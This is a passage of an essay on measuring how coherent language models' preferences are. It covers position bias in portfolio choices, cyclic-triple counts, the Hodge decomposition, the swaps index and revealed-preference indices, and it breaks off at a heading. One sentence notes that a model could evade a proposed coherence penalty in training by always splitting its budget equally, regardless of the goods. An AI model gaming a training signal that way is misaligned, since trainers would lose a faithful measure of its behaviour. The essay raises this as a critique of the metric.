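Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested the first assumption directly. They asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios, A and B, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation (how much the return varies). The models had to answer with a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step, so they could not reason first. In one set of questions, the two portfolios were identical except for their positions and letters.

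The score for each question, which they call the reflexivity index, is:

R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model answers A and B. An even split gives a score of 1, a 60–40 split gives 0.8, and a model that always picks the same letter gets 0. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, averaged 0.836, which corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42. Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.000, so it picked the same letter practically every time. The five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whose weights are not public all scored below 0.08.

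A low score may not be harmless, because position bias can also decide choices between options that differ. A shopper who always takes the nearer of two identical tins loses nothing, and Buchanan and Foster write that position bias has no economic consequence because it appears only between identical portfolios. But their own appendix reports it between different portfolios too. They presented pairs of different portfolios in both orders to the seven models with public weights, and counted how often a model picked the same position both times, which meant that position had decided the choice. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14 per cent of pairs where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42 per cent of pairs that were equally good according to a utility function.

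The identical-portfolio score doesn't predict which models let position decide these trade-offs between return and risk:

| Model | Score on identical portfolios | Trade-offs decided by position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 15.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 9.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 16.1% |
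| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 4.4% |

Gemma 4 has the worst score on identical portfolios but lets position decide the fewest trade-offs. Part of the explanation is that the index depends on how sharply a model responds to any difference. A model gives each possible token a number, called a logit, and the gap between the logits for A and B determines how often it picks each. The index can also be written as:

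R = 2 / (1 + exp(gap / temperature))

A gap of 1.4 produces roughly an 80–20 split and a score of 0.40 at a temperature of 1, but a 94–6 split and a score of 0.11 at a temperature of 0.5. Models also differ in the size of their logits. Buchanan and Foster estimate that Gemma 4's logits respond almost forty times as strongly to a portfolio's value as Llama 3.1 8B's do. Llama's choices may look evenly split partly because its logits respond weakly to everything, so I would not rank models by this index.

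### Is position bias a preference?

If a preference is a disposition to choose, as behaviourists hold, then a consistent tendency to choose the first option could count as a preference. We would only have to redescribe the options as "this portfolio, listed first" and "this portfolio, listed second".

Always picking the first of two identical portfolios can't be a preference for one over the other, because they are the same portfolio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats indifference between an option and itself as part of what "indifference" means. An indifferent model still has to answer, and always picking the first option is a consistent way to break a tie. Buchanan and Foster require equal probabilities, which is a stronger condition than indifference.

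The trade-offs are better evidence because in them position decides between portfolios that really differ. Dreier's approach suggests also testing whether a model would accept a lower return to have its chosen portfolio listed first. Buchanan and Foster didn't try this, but they did ask four models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The estimated position bias grew in all four, and in Qwen 3 8B it switched from the first position to the second. If Qwen valued having its chosen portfolio listed first, it would be odd for explaining its reasoning to reverse that value, so the bias looks more like a side effect of how the models produce answers.

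Buchanan and Foster remove position bias before they look for cycles. They present each pair in both orders and take half the difference between the two gaps. Suppose the gap in favour of position A is 1.5 in the original order and −0.5 after the portfolios swap places. They attribute half the difference, 1.0, to the portfolios and the remaining 0.5 to position. After this correction, the models' transitivity scores range from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1.000 for several others. Those scores assume that position has no value, which is easy to accept because a portfolio's place on a list doesn't affect what the investor receives.

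### Wording, roles and "more is better"

Ignoring differences in wording is a larger commitment. Mamou discusses a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. People choose between two programmes, which the experimenters describe in two ways:

| | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Described by survivors | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody |
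| Described by deaths | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die |

People usually prefer the certain programme when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the risky one when they are described as deaths. These choices are inconsistent if people care only about how many live. Mamou points out that calling them inconsistent assumes "be saved" and "not die" are equivalent, and someone might read "200 people will be saved" as leaving open whether others could survive.

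This defence is harder to apply to Buchanan and Foster's rewordings, which give the same returns and standard deviations each time. Replacing "choose" with "select" and making similar small changes lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on identical portfolios from 0.836 to 0.400. Setting out the portfolios in a compact table raised Ministral 3 8B's score from 0.088 to 0.725 and reduced Llama 3.1 8B's estimated aversion to risk to about one-sixtieth of its original value. If these prompts are all versions of the same question, Llama has no stable attitude to risk. Someone could still defend it as coherent by saying that the prompts are different questions and that it has a different attitude to risk in each.

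Holding the role fixed goes further, since a model might coherently choose one portfolio for itself and another for a cautious retiree.

The assumption that more of a good feature is better is an assumption about what the agent should want. All twelve models satisfied Buchanan and Foster's version of it, giving the higher probability to any portfolio that had both a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. But Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that rationality alone doesn't require this, because someone who enjoys risk may prefer the riskier portfolio.

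They rely on the same assumption when they add a third portfolio that is worse on both counts than the original two and check whether the odds between those two stay the same. A score of 1 means the odds don't change. Scores range from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. Maurice could object that an option can change with the alternatives to it, as staying at home did for him. It is hard to see what a bad third portfolio could change about the other two. But a shift in the odds doesn't necessarily change which of them the model prefers.

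## How can distance from coherence be measured without a correct ranking?

A researcher can measure how far a set of choices is from coherence without knowing the right ranking. They compare the choices with every coherent ranking and count the disagreements with each. The smallest count is the distance from coherence. The park assistant that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A disagrees with three of the six possible rankings on one choice each, and with the other three on two. Its distance is therefore 1, even though nobody can say which of the three nearest rankings it ought to have.

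This method doesn't favour any ranking in advance, because every coherent ranking, however strange, gets a perfect score of 0.

Carpentiere, Giarlotta and Watson (2023), in *A rational measure of irrationality*, measure distance from coherence in three steps. They decide which patterns of choice count as rational, choose a way to measure the distance between any two patterns, and take the distance from the agent's pattern to the nearest rational one. None of these steps specifies which option is best, but the decisions made in the first two affect the score.

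Philosophers have measured incoherent beliefs in a similar way. Someone who is 60 per cent confident that it will rain and 60 per cent confident that it won't is incoherent, because the two figures should add up to 100. If we measure distance by adding the squares of the changes, the nearest coherent beliefs are 50 and 50, whether or not it rains. Julia Staffel's *Measuring the Overall Incoherence of Credence Functions* (2015) compares measures that look for coherent subsets of an agent's beliefs, measures based on sure losses from bets, and measures of distance to the nearest coherent beliefs. It concludes that one of the betting measures and a corresponding distance measure are particularly well suited to capturing overall incoherence. Anyone who measures incoherent preferences must first decide what to count, because a choice between two parks, unlike a degree of belief, doesn't come as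 a number.

### Reversals and cyclic triples

One thing to count is reversals, the smallest number of preferences that an agent would have to reverse to become coherent. An older alternative, from Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, is to count cyclic triples, which are sets of three options whose preferences form a cycle. Kendall's coefficient turns this count into a score:

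coefficient = 1 − (number of cyclic triples ÷ largest possible number)

For n options, the largest possible number of cyclic triples is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. A coefficient of 1 means there are no cycles, and 0 means the number of cyclic triples is at this maximum.

Suppose two assistants, Cedar and Elm, each compare five parks in pairs. Each follows the ranking A, B, C, D, E in nine of its ten choices. In the remaining choice, Cedar prefers C to A, and Elm prefers E to A.

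| | Cedar (C over A) | Elm (E over A) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals needed | 1 | 1 |
| Cyclic triples | 1 | 3 |
| Largest possible number of cyclic triples | 5 | 5 |
| Kendall's coefficient | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Elm's cyclic triples are A-B-E, A-C-E and A-D-E. All three include the preference for E over A, and no other single reversal would remove them all, so A, B, C, D, E is the only nearest ranking. Cedar has one cyclic triple, A-B-C, and reversing any of the three preferences in it would make Cedar coherent, so Cedar's choices don't show which preference is the error. Its nearest rankings are A, B, C, D, E; B, C, A, D, E; and C, A, B, D, E.

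Elm has more cyclic triples because more parks lie between A and E than between A and C. When an agent prefers a lower-ranked option to a higher-ranked one but otherwise follows its ranking, it creates one cyclic triple for each option between the two. Preferring B to A would create none, because the agent's preferences would then fit the ranking B, A, C, D, E, which is also coherent.

Counting cyclic triples gives more weight to preferring the worst park to the best, which may seem right, but how much more depends on which parks the researcher includes. Suppose we add ten new parks, and Cedar ranks them all between A and C. Its preference for C over A now creates 11 cyclic triples instead of one, although Cedar hasn't changed its mind about anything. The number of reversals is still 1, but Cedar's coefficient rises from 0.8 to 0.92 because the largest possible number of cyclic triples has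 gone up from 5 to 140.

Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, noted that Kendall and Babington Smith gave only simplicity and convenience as reasons for counting cyclic triples. The count is convenient because we can calculate it from the number of comparisons each option wins. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others, and an option with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples. Elm's parks have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, so 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 of the ten triples have no cycle, and the other three are cyclic.

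Finding the smallest number of reversals is much harder. A computer can easily check all 120 rankings of five parks, but the 50 items that Chawla and colleagues used have about 3 × 10^64 rankings, too many to check. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Researchers with many options may have to settle for a ranking close to the best.

The nearest ranking may also not be the one the agent would endorse. Elm may have thought carefully about A and E and answered the other nine questions carelessly. E over A counts as the mistake only because it conflicts with more of Elm's other answers.

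### What coin-flipping would score

If an assistant makes every choice by flipping a coin, the three comparisons between any three options can come out in eight equally likely ways. Two of the eight are cycles, one in each direction, so on average a quarter of the assistant's triples are cyclic.

With five parks, a coin-flipper averages 2.5 cyclic triples out of ten, which gives an average coefficient of 0.5. Elm scores 0.4, which is worse than the average coin-flipper, even though nine of its ten choices fit a single ranking. With 50 options, the coin-flipper averages 4,900 cyclic triples out of a possible 5,200, and its average coefficient is about 0.06. A coefficient of 0.5 is no better than chance in a test with five options but far better than chance in a test with 50. The share of triples that are cyclic is easier to compare between tests, because the coin-flipper's share averages a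 quarter for any number of options.

Small tests are also easy to pass by luck. An agent that flips a coin for each of the ten pairs of parks can give 1,024 different sets of answers. Of these, 120 match a ranking of the five parks, so the agent looks perfectly coherent about 12 per cent of the time.

### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

Counting reversals or cyclic triples leaves out how strongly an agent prefers one option to another. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) includes these strengths. Its method, the Hodge decomposition, gives each option a score so that the differences between scores match the stated strengths as closely as possible. Those differences are the ranking part of the preferences, and what remains of the stated strengths is the cyclic part.

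For example, suppose an agent says that A is worth $3 more than B, B is worth $2 more than C, and A is worth only $2 more than C. The ranking A, B, C fits all three answers, but the amounts don't add up, since A should be worth $5 more than C. The method splits the answers like this:

| Comparison | Stated difference | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | $3 | $2 | $1 |
| B minus C | $2 | $1 | $1 |
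| C minus A | −$2 | −$3 | $1 |

The ranking part adds up to zero around the loop, as the differences between any three scores must. In the cyclic part, each option beats the next by $1. To compare the sizes of the two parts, we add up the squares in each column. The total is 17, of which 14 comes from the ranking part and 3 from the cyclic part, so the cyclic part is about 18 per cent of the total.

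Jiang and colleagues describe the size of the cyclic part as a certificate of reliability for the ranking. The scores summarise the data well if this part is small, but no ranking does if it is large. The calculation is an ordinary least-squares fit, which is fast even with many options.

The Hodge decomposition can also find cycles that a count of triples would miss. If a researcher asks about only some pairs, as Mazeika and colleagues did, six options could form a ring in which each beats the next, without any three of them forming a cycle. The decomposition separates these longer cycles from cycles among three options. Jiang and colleagues suggest that when most of the inconsistency lies in the short cycles, a ranking may be reliable for options that are far apart but not for close neighbours. For example, diners might disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza but agree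 that all three rank below caviar and truffles.

The decomposition is less useful for choices between A and B. If we record each win as 1 and each loss as −1, the preferences of a perfectly coherent agent that ranks A over B over C still have a cyclic part, because A over B and B over C add up to 2, but A over C counts for only 1. With five parks, the cyclic part is 20 per cent of the total for a perfectly coherent agent, 36 per cent for Cedar and 68 per cent for Elm. When the researcher asks about every pair equally often, these percentages depend only on the number of cyclic triples, so they add nothing to Kendall's count. The decomposition therefore needs answers that come in degrees, such as prices or win rates.

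### Prices that no utility function fits

Some AI agents work out what a person wants by asking a language model how much that person would pay for something. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, a study led from Cornell University, tested whether any single utility function could account for such prices. They gave models a short description of a person, such as someone who mainly wants a low fare and will accept a less convenient flight. They then asked two kinds of question:

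- What is the most this person would pay for this flight?
- Given two flights with listed prices, how much would the price of the second have to change for this person to be indifferent between them?

Suppose a model answers that the person would pay up to $400 for flight X and $300 for flight Y, and the listed prices are $360 and $220. Flight X is then worth $40 more than its price and flight Y $80 more, so the price of Y would have to rise by $40 to make the two equally attractive. If the model says $10 when asked directly for this increase, its answers are inconsistent by $30. The best-fitting values are $410 for X and $290 for Y, which imply answers that differ from each of the model's three answers by $10. The distance from coherence is the square root of the average squared difference, which is also $10 here.

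Ford and colleagues asked 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels, using three descriptions of a person for each kind of purchase. Every model answered each question 15 times, in separate conversations, and the researchers averaged the answers. They fitted a separate utility function for each description and let every flight, apartment or hotel room have any value at all. The table gives the average departure from the best fit, rounded to the nearest dollar, with the percentage of the average listed price in brackets:

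| Model | Flights | Apartments (monthly rent) | Hotels (per night) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (5%) | $38 (2%) | $109 (20%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2%) | $48 (2%) | $104 (19%) |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4%) | $52 (2%) | $106 (19%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3%) | $74 (3%) | $128 (23%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (5%) | $142 (6%) | $198 (36%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5%) | $65 (3%) | $247 (45%) |

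For five of the six models, the departures were too large to be chance on all nine descriptions. Qwen's were too large on only four, even though it had the largest average departure for hotels. This is probably because Qwen's answers varied more from one conversation to the next, which makes a departure harder to distinguish from chance. With only 15 answers to each question, some of that variation is also counted as part of the departure.

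The hotel figures look much worse than the others, but the tests weren't equally hard. For each description of a traveller, the flight questions gave 38 average answers, and the fit could adjust the values of 19 flights to match them. The hotel questions gave 23 average answers, but the fit could adjust the values of only three kinds of room.

The models' prices for single items often conflicted with their direct comparisons, in 42 to 88 per cent of the 48 pairs depending on the model. Sometimes the two methods differed on which offer was better. Counting only cases too clear to be chance, this happened in six pairs for Claude Opus 4.8 and in one each for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. An agent that booked flights for someone could therefore choose a different flight depending on how its designer had worded the question.

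The researchers also split a single change, such as a longer flight, into smaller steps and added up the models' answers for each step. With more steps, the sum tended to differ more from the model's direct answer. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap grew from 8 per cent of the price with two steps to 36 per cent with 16, though the test split only four changes in this way. The result is a little like the self-torturer, whose judgments of small steps don't add up to his judgment of the whole.

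These departures count as incoherence only if we accept an extra constraint, that the value of an offer equals the value of the item minus its price. This implies that a dollar is worth the same whatever else a person is paying. A renter close to the limit of her budget might care much more about a rise from $3,300 to $3,400 than about one from $1,400 to $1,500, without being irrational. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out tight budgets. They also didn't ask people the same questions, so we don't know whether the models are less consistent than the people whose preferences they were estimating.

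### Are all reversals equally serious?

The main objection to these measures is that they have to weigh inconsistencies against one another, and giving them equal weight is an assumption about what matters. Suppose two models are each one reversal away from a coherent ranking of Mazeika's outcomes. The first would have to reverse its preference for a horse over a kayak, and the second its preference for a kayak over a ten per cent fall in global poverty. Both models get the same score. Many people would call the second error more serious, but they would be relying on their own view that poverty matters more than kayaks. Giving the two errors equal weight also relies on a view, that they are equally serious.

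The same problem affects the Cornell study, which gives every question equal weight. Ford and colleagues say that this choice defines what they are measuring, and that other weights would define a different best fit.

It would be better to measure the sizes of an agent's errors by what matters to the agent, but an incoherent agent has no utility function to measure them with. A researcher could use the money at stake or the win rates instead, though both require further assumptions.

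Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, get the weights from the agent's choices. Their measure, the swaps index, uses menus that can contain more than two options. For any ranking, they count how many options on the menu rank above the one the agent chose. These are the options that would have to swap places with the chosen one for the choice to fit the ranking. The index is:

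I = the smallest value, over all rankings, of the average number of swaps per choice

Suppose two shoppers each choose x over y, y over z and x over z when offered two items at a time. Offered all three, one takes y and the other takes z. Under the ranking x, y, z, the shopper who takes y passes over one better option, and the shopper who takes z passes over two. No other ranking does better for either shopper. Dividing by the four choices each shopper made gives scores of 1/4 and 2/4. Taking z counts as the bigger mistake because the shopper rejected z in both pairs that included it, not because the researcher dislikes z.

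Carpentiere and colleagues use the same pair of cases to criticise an earlier measure by Christian Klamler, which counts how many items two patterns of choice disagree about on each menu. It gives both shoppers a score of 2. In their own measure, a choice from a large menu also carries over to the smaller menus within it. The shopper who takes y from all three items ought to take y when only x and y are available, which conflicts with one of her actual choices, and her score is 2. The choice of the shopper who takes z conflicts with two of her other choices, and her score is 3.

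That score of 3 depends on what Carpentiere and colleagues count as rational. The nearest rational pattern, by their definition, comes from someone who prefers z to x and x to y but has no preference between y and z, which violates transitivity. It qualifies because they accept any choices that a preference relation can explain, even an intransitive one. If they accepted only complete and transitive rankings, the second shopper would score 4. They also offer a version that adjusts the distance according to how transitive the nearest rational pattern is.

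In practice, the swaps index and simpler measures often give similar results. Apesteguia and Ballester applied the index to an experiment in which 128 children and young adults each chose bundles of two goods from 11 menus. Seventy of them were perfectly consistent. Ranking the other 58 by the index gave almost the same order as ranking them by a simpler measure, the smallest share of choices that must be discarded to make the rest coherent (the rank correlation was 0.97). But the two measures ordered some participants differently. One participant needed only two discarded choices but five swaps, while another needed three of each. Apesteguia and Ballester regard the first participant, whose mistakes were fewer but worse, as the less rational of the two.

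Most researchers give language models forced choices between two options, and for these the swaps index is no more informative than a count of mistakes. The agent can pass over at most one better option, so each mistake counts as exactly one swap. Cedar and Elm both score 0.1, which is also their number of reversals divided by the number of questions. To learn whether one of Elm's mistakes is worse than another, a researcher would need to offer it three or more parks at a time.

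Larger menus don't remove the assumption of equal weights either. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that only the swaps index, up to a choice of scale, satisfies a set of seven conditions. One of them, neutrality, requires that the score stay the same if the options exchange names. A model that confuses kayaks with horses must then get the same score as one that makes the same pattern of mistakes about poverty and disease. Another condition prevents the score from using any information about how far apart the options are in value.

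Counting swaps also makes the score depend on how many similar options are on the menu. An assistant's choice of a bad park counts as one swap if the menu has one good park, but as ten if it has ten nearly identical good parks, even though the council ends up with the same bad park and loses roughly the same amount.

Apesteguia and Ballester accept that a researcher may know more about the options and want to use that knowledge. Without neutrality, the remaining six conditions allow a different weight for each pair of options, so choosing a kayak over a fall in poverty could count for more than choosing a kayak over a horse. An agent with any coherent ranking still scores 0, so the weights don't determine which option should come first. But they can change which of two incoherent agents scores worse and which ranking is nearest. If Cedar's preference for C over A has a weight of 3 and its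 other preferences have a weight of 1, reversing that preference counts for more than reversing any other, so A, B, C, D, E is no longer one of Cedar's nearest rankings.

Apesteguia and Ballester also show when the nearest ranking is the agent's true one. Suppose an agent has a true ranking but sometimes makes mistakes. If it chooses the better of any two options more often than the worse, across all menus that contain both, the true ranking minimises the number of swaps. This holds for agents that add random errors to their utilities, and for agents that occasionally pick something other than their favourite by accident.

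It can fail for an agent that overlooks good options, such as a model that ignores the end of a long list when the best option always comes last. Lu and Netzer, who extend the index to consumers choosing how much of each good to buy, also find that some models of imperfect choice violate the condition they need. The result also assumes that a true ranking exists. Apesteguia and Ballester show that ties for the nearest ranking are extremely rare when the frequencies of different choices can take any value. But a test that presents every pair equally often can easily produce a tie, as it does with Cedar.

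## Can the money an agent could be made to lose measure its incoherence?

One way to compare an agent's inconsistencies is by how much money each would cost it. A $50 inconsistency counts for more than a $2 one, and nobody has to decide whether preferences about kayaks matter more than preferences about poverty. Economists have measured shoppers' incoherence this way for about fifty years, and some researchers now use their methods on language models.

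The methods require prices, and a forced choice between two parks doesn't involve any. So a researcher gives the agent a budget, sets a price for each good, and lets the agent decide how much of each to buy.

### What purchases reveal

Suppose an office assistant spends $10 a week on coffee and tea, and the prices change between two weeks:

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | What it buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
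|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 coffees, 2 teas | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 4 teas | $10 | $8 |

In week 1 the assistant could have bought the week 2 basket and had $2 left for more tea. It bought the week 1 basket instead, which suggests that it prefers that basket. In week 2 it could likewise have bought the week 1 basket, but it chose the week 2 basket. Economists call a preference inferred from a purchase a revealed preference. The assistant's two revealed preferences contradict each other because it buys more of whichever drink is more expensive.

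Buying one basket of goods reveals a preference for it over any other basket that cost no more at the time, and a strict preference over any that cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one is strict.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function fits them, so that every purchase was the best the agent could afford. This excludes functions that would fit anything, such as one that gives every basket the same utility. To find out whether a suitable function exists, we look for a utility u for each basket and a positive number λ for each purchase, which represents the value of an extra dollar at that time. For every two purchases s and t, these numbers must satisfy:

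u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of basket s at the prices of purchase t − amount spent on purchase t)

For the assistant, this gives two conditions:

- u(2) − u(1) ≤ λ(1) × (8 − 10) = −2λ(1)
- u(1) − u(2) ≤ λ(2) × (8 − 10) = −2λ(2)

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2 × (λ(1) + λ(2)), which is impossible because both λs are positive. No suitable utility function fits the assistant's purchases.

### From a contradiction to a number

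Afriat's cost-efficiency index measures how far we must shrink the agent's budgets to remove the contradictions. We choose a fraction e and infer that the agent prefers the basket it bought to another only if the other basket cost no more than e times what the agent spent. At e = 0.9, the assistant's $10 counts as $9, which still covers the $8 basket, and the contradiction remains. It disappears once e falls below 0.8, so the index is 0.8. An agent that satisfies GARP scores 1.

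The money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) introduced in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measures what a trader could earn from the contradiction. Suppose the two sets of prices keep alternating. The trader buys each basket for $8 in the week when the assistant doesn't want it, and sells it to the assistant for $10 in the week when it does. This earns $4 for every $20 that the assistant spends, so the index is 0.2. In general, for any cycle of purchases:

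money pump index = 1 − (cost of buying the next basket in the cycle at each set of prices ÷ amount the agent spent)

The two indices agree about this assistant but can disagree about other agents. The table adds two more agents. One is an example from *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021), with its amounts multiplied by ten, and I explain the other below. All three agents spend $10 a week.

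| | Cost of the other basket in week 1 | Cost of the other basket in week 2 | Cost-efficiency index | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | $8 | $8 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Echenique's example | $5 | $8 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| Agent with a tie | $10 | $7 | 1 | 0.15 |

The cost-efficiency index depends only on the purchase in a cycle where the agent passed up the smallest saving, because shrinking the budgets enough to cancel that saving breaks the cycle. The money pump index adds up all the savings the agent passed up in the cycle.

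An agent with many purchases may have many cycles, and Echenique and colleagues suggest taking the mean or median of the index over all of them. They found that 396 of 494 American households violated GARP at least once in supermarket records from 1991 to 1993. The index was around 6 per cent of food spending, or about $12.80 a month. They couldn't rule out that errors in the recorded prices explained the violations.

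Each household had 26 purchases, which could form about 4 × 10^25 cycles. A comment by Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, also called *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, showed that computing the mean or median is impractical for large sets of purchases. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) estimates both by randomly sampling small sets of cycles from which all the others can be built. The estimates for the 396 households took seconds and closely matched the earlier results from cycles of at most four purchases.

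The mean can also fall when a shopper adds contradictions, which makes the shopper look more coherent. In Kader's worked example, a shopper makes three purchases that contain three cycles, worth 25, 20 and 12.5 per cent of the money spent on them. The first two purchases contain only the 25 per cent cycle, so the third adds two cycles but lowers the mean from 25 to about 19 per cent.

### Andrews's case for testing models this way

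In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) argues that these methods suit language models because people don't have to supply correct answers. A researcher can generate thousands of budgets, ask a model to spend them, and check whether the purchases are consistent with each other.

Andrews's argument relies on Afriat's theorem, by which purchases satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise some suitable utility function. So if a model's purchases satisfy GARP, no other test of those purchases could show that they don't fit such a function. A benchmark that checks only a few selected rules can't guarantee this. Andrews also suggests using 1 minus the cost-efficiency index as a penalty in training, which would push a model towards coherence without specifying what it should value.

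A model could easily avoid the penalty by always spending half its budget on each good. Its purchases would then fit a utility function and it would score 1, even if it ignored what the goods were. Andrews proposes the penalty only as an addition to other training signals.

The cost-efficiency index can also equal 1 when an agent violates GARP, as it does for the agent with a tie. Suppose coffee and tea both cost $1 in week 1, and this agent spends $10 on 2 coffees and 8 teas. In week 2 coffee costs $1.50 and tea $0.50, and it spends $10 on 5 of each. The week 2 basket would also have cost $10 in week 1, and the week 1 basket would have cost only $7 in week 2, so the purchases violate GARP. But because the two baskets cost the same in week 1, even the tiniest reduction in the budgets removes the contradiction, and the index is 1. Echenique and colleagues constructed a case with three purchases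 in which the cost-efficiency index is 1 and the money pump index is as close to 100 per cent as one likes.

Andrews solves this by drawing the prices at random from a continuous range, independently for each question. The probability that a basket costs exactly the whole budget at another question's prices is then zero, because those prices would have to satisfy an exact equation. So, with probability one, a model with an index of 1 satisfies GARP. His proof assumes that the model spends its whole budget and that each choice depends only on the prices and budget in that question, which is a reason to ask each question in a separate conversation. Prices in dollars and cents don't come from a continuous range, so in practice exact ties could still occur, though rarely.

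The money pump index doesn't have this problem, since it is positive whenever an agent violates GARP. Andrews is wary of using it in training because it can jump when the agent's choices barely change. If the agent with a tie had bought very slightly more tea and less coffee in week 2, its basket would have cost just over $10 at week 1 prices. GARP would then hold, and the index would drop from 0.15 to 0.

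He also describes a test for choices between investments that pay off in different circumstances. It would detect a model that has coherent beliefs and coherent preferences but fails to combine them. He found no published results for language models.

### What does a score of 0.8 mean?

Many economists read a cost-efficiency index of 0.8 as showing that a consumer wastes 20 per cent of her income. Echenique objects that waste means spending more than necessary to achieve some goal, and the goal here is unclear. It can't be the consumer's utility, because no utility function fits her choices. If the goal is to get the same baskets, the consumer in his example, whose index is 0.8, could have saved 35 per cent rather than 20 by buying each basket at the other week's prices.

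Read more carefully, an index of 0.8 means that, for some utility function, the consumer could never have done as well with less than 80 per cent of what she spent. For any other utility function, she could have saved 20 per cent, or as close to it as one likes, on at least one purchase. Polisson and Quah defend an interpretation of this kind in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) and see no difficulty in understanding the index. Echenique accepts their wording, but it is a much weaker claim than "she wastes a fifth of her income".

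Echenique also objects to using the index to rank people. In his example, Alice and Bob each switch between two sets of tastes, which he calls Jekyll and Hyde. Alice shops as Hyde in nine periods out of ten, and Bob alternates. Alice seems more consistent, but both score 0.8, because the index depends on how badly Jekyll's purchases conflict with Hyde's and not on how often Jekyll shops.

In another example, with four goods, the index improves as Hyde's and Jekyll's tastes move apart. When Hyde divides nearly all the money equally between two goods and Jekyll divides it between the other two, the index is about 0.42. When each spends nearly everything on a single good, it rises to about 0.5. Echenique says the money pump index has the same problem. I find this example less convincing than the one with Alice and Bob. Hyde and Jekyll buy almost nothing in common in either case, so whether their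 tastes have moved apart depends on how one measures the distance, and Echenique concedes that his measure is arbitrary.

### GPT-3.5 on a budget

The first study to apply these methods to a language model tested GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, told it to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods. It did this 25 times at different prices to produce one score, and the researchers collected 100 scores for each of four pairs of goods:

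- two risky assets
- money today and money in a month
- money for itself and money for a stranger
- meat and tomatoes

They also gave the same kinds of task to 347 Americans. The table shows the average cost-efficiency index:

| | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices restated | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
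| GPT-3.5, choosing from 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

The original questions gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". Restating them as "Y points = 1 unit" left every budget unchanged, but GPT-3.5 became much less coherent. In the sharing task, it tended to buy relatively more of whichever good was more expensive when prices were restated this way. People also became less consistent when the format changed, but the drop was smaller. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an unfamiliar format the model may have fallen back on common phrases in its training text, such as "50-50 split". If so, the lower scores may reflect trouble understanding the question more than conflicting preferences.

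High scores mean little if almost any choices would get them. To check this, Chen and colleagues used a method that the economist Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987, which measures how often random choices violate GARP. They simulated shoppers who picked a random point on each budget line, and 99.9 per cent of them violated GARP. By the same check, the office assistant's two weeks would be a very weak test. A random shopper would violate GARP only one time in nine, because each week's purchase would have to fall in the third of the budget line where it would cost less at the other week's prices.

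Echenique points out that tests can differ in ways that the results of random shoppers don't show. Suppose one of three goods is on sale each week at a tenth of its usual price. Hyde spends 98 per cent of his money on good 2, and Jekyll spends the same share of his on good 3. If good 3 is on sale when Hyde shops and good 2 is on sale when Jekyll shops, the index is about 0.2. If good 1 is on sale when Jekyll shops instead, there is no violation. Random shoppers would do equally well in both tests, because each test puts two different goods on sale.

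Using only two goods also limits what the study could find. With two goods, purchases can't form a longer cycle unless two of the purchases already conflict, so the test could not have caught an agent like the park assistant, whose choices conflict only when three options are considered together. Andrews thinks tests with more goods and more budgets would be more demanding, and language models can answer far more questions than human volunteers can.

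### Exploiting models directly

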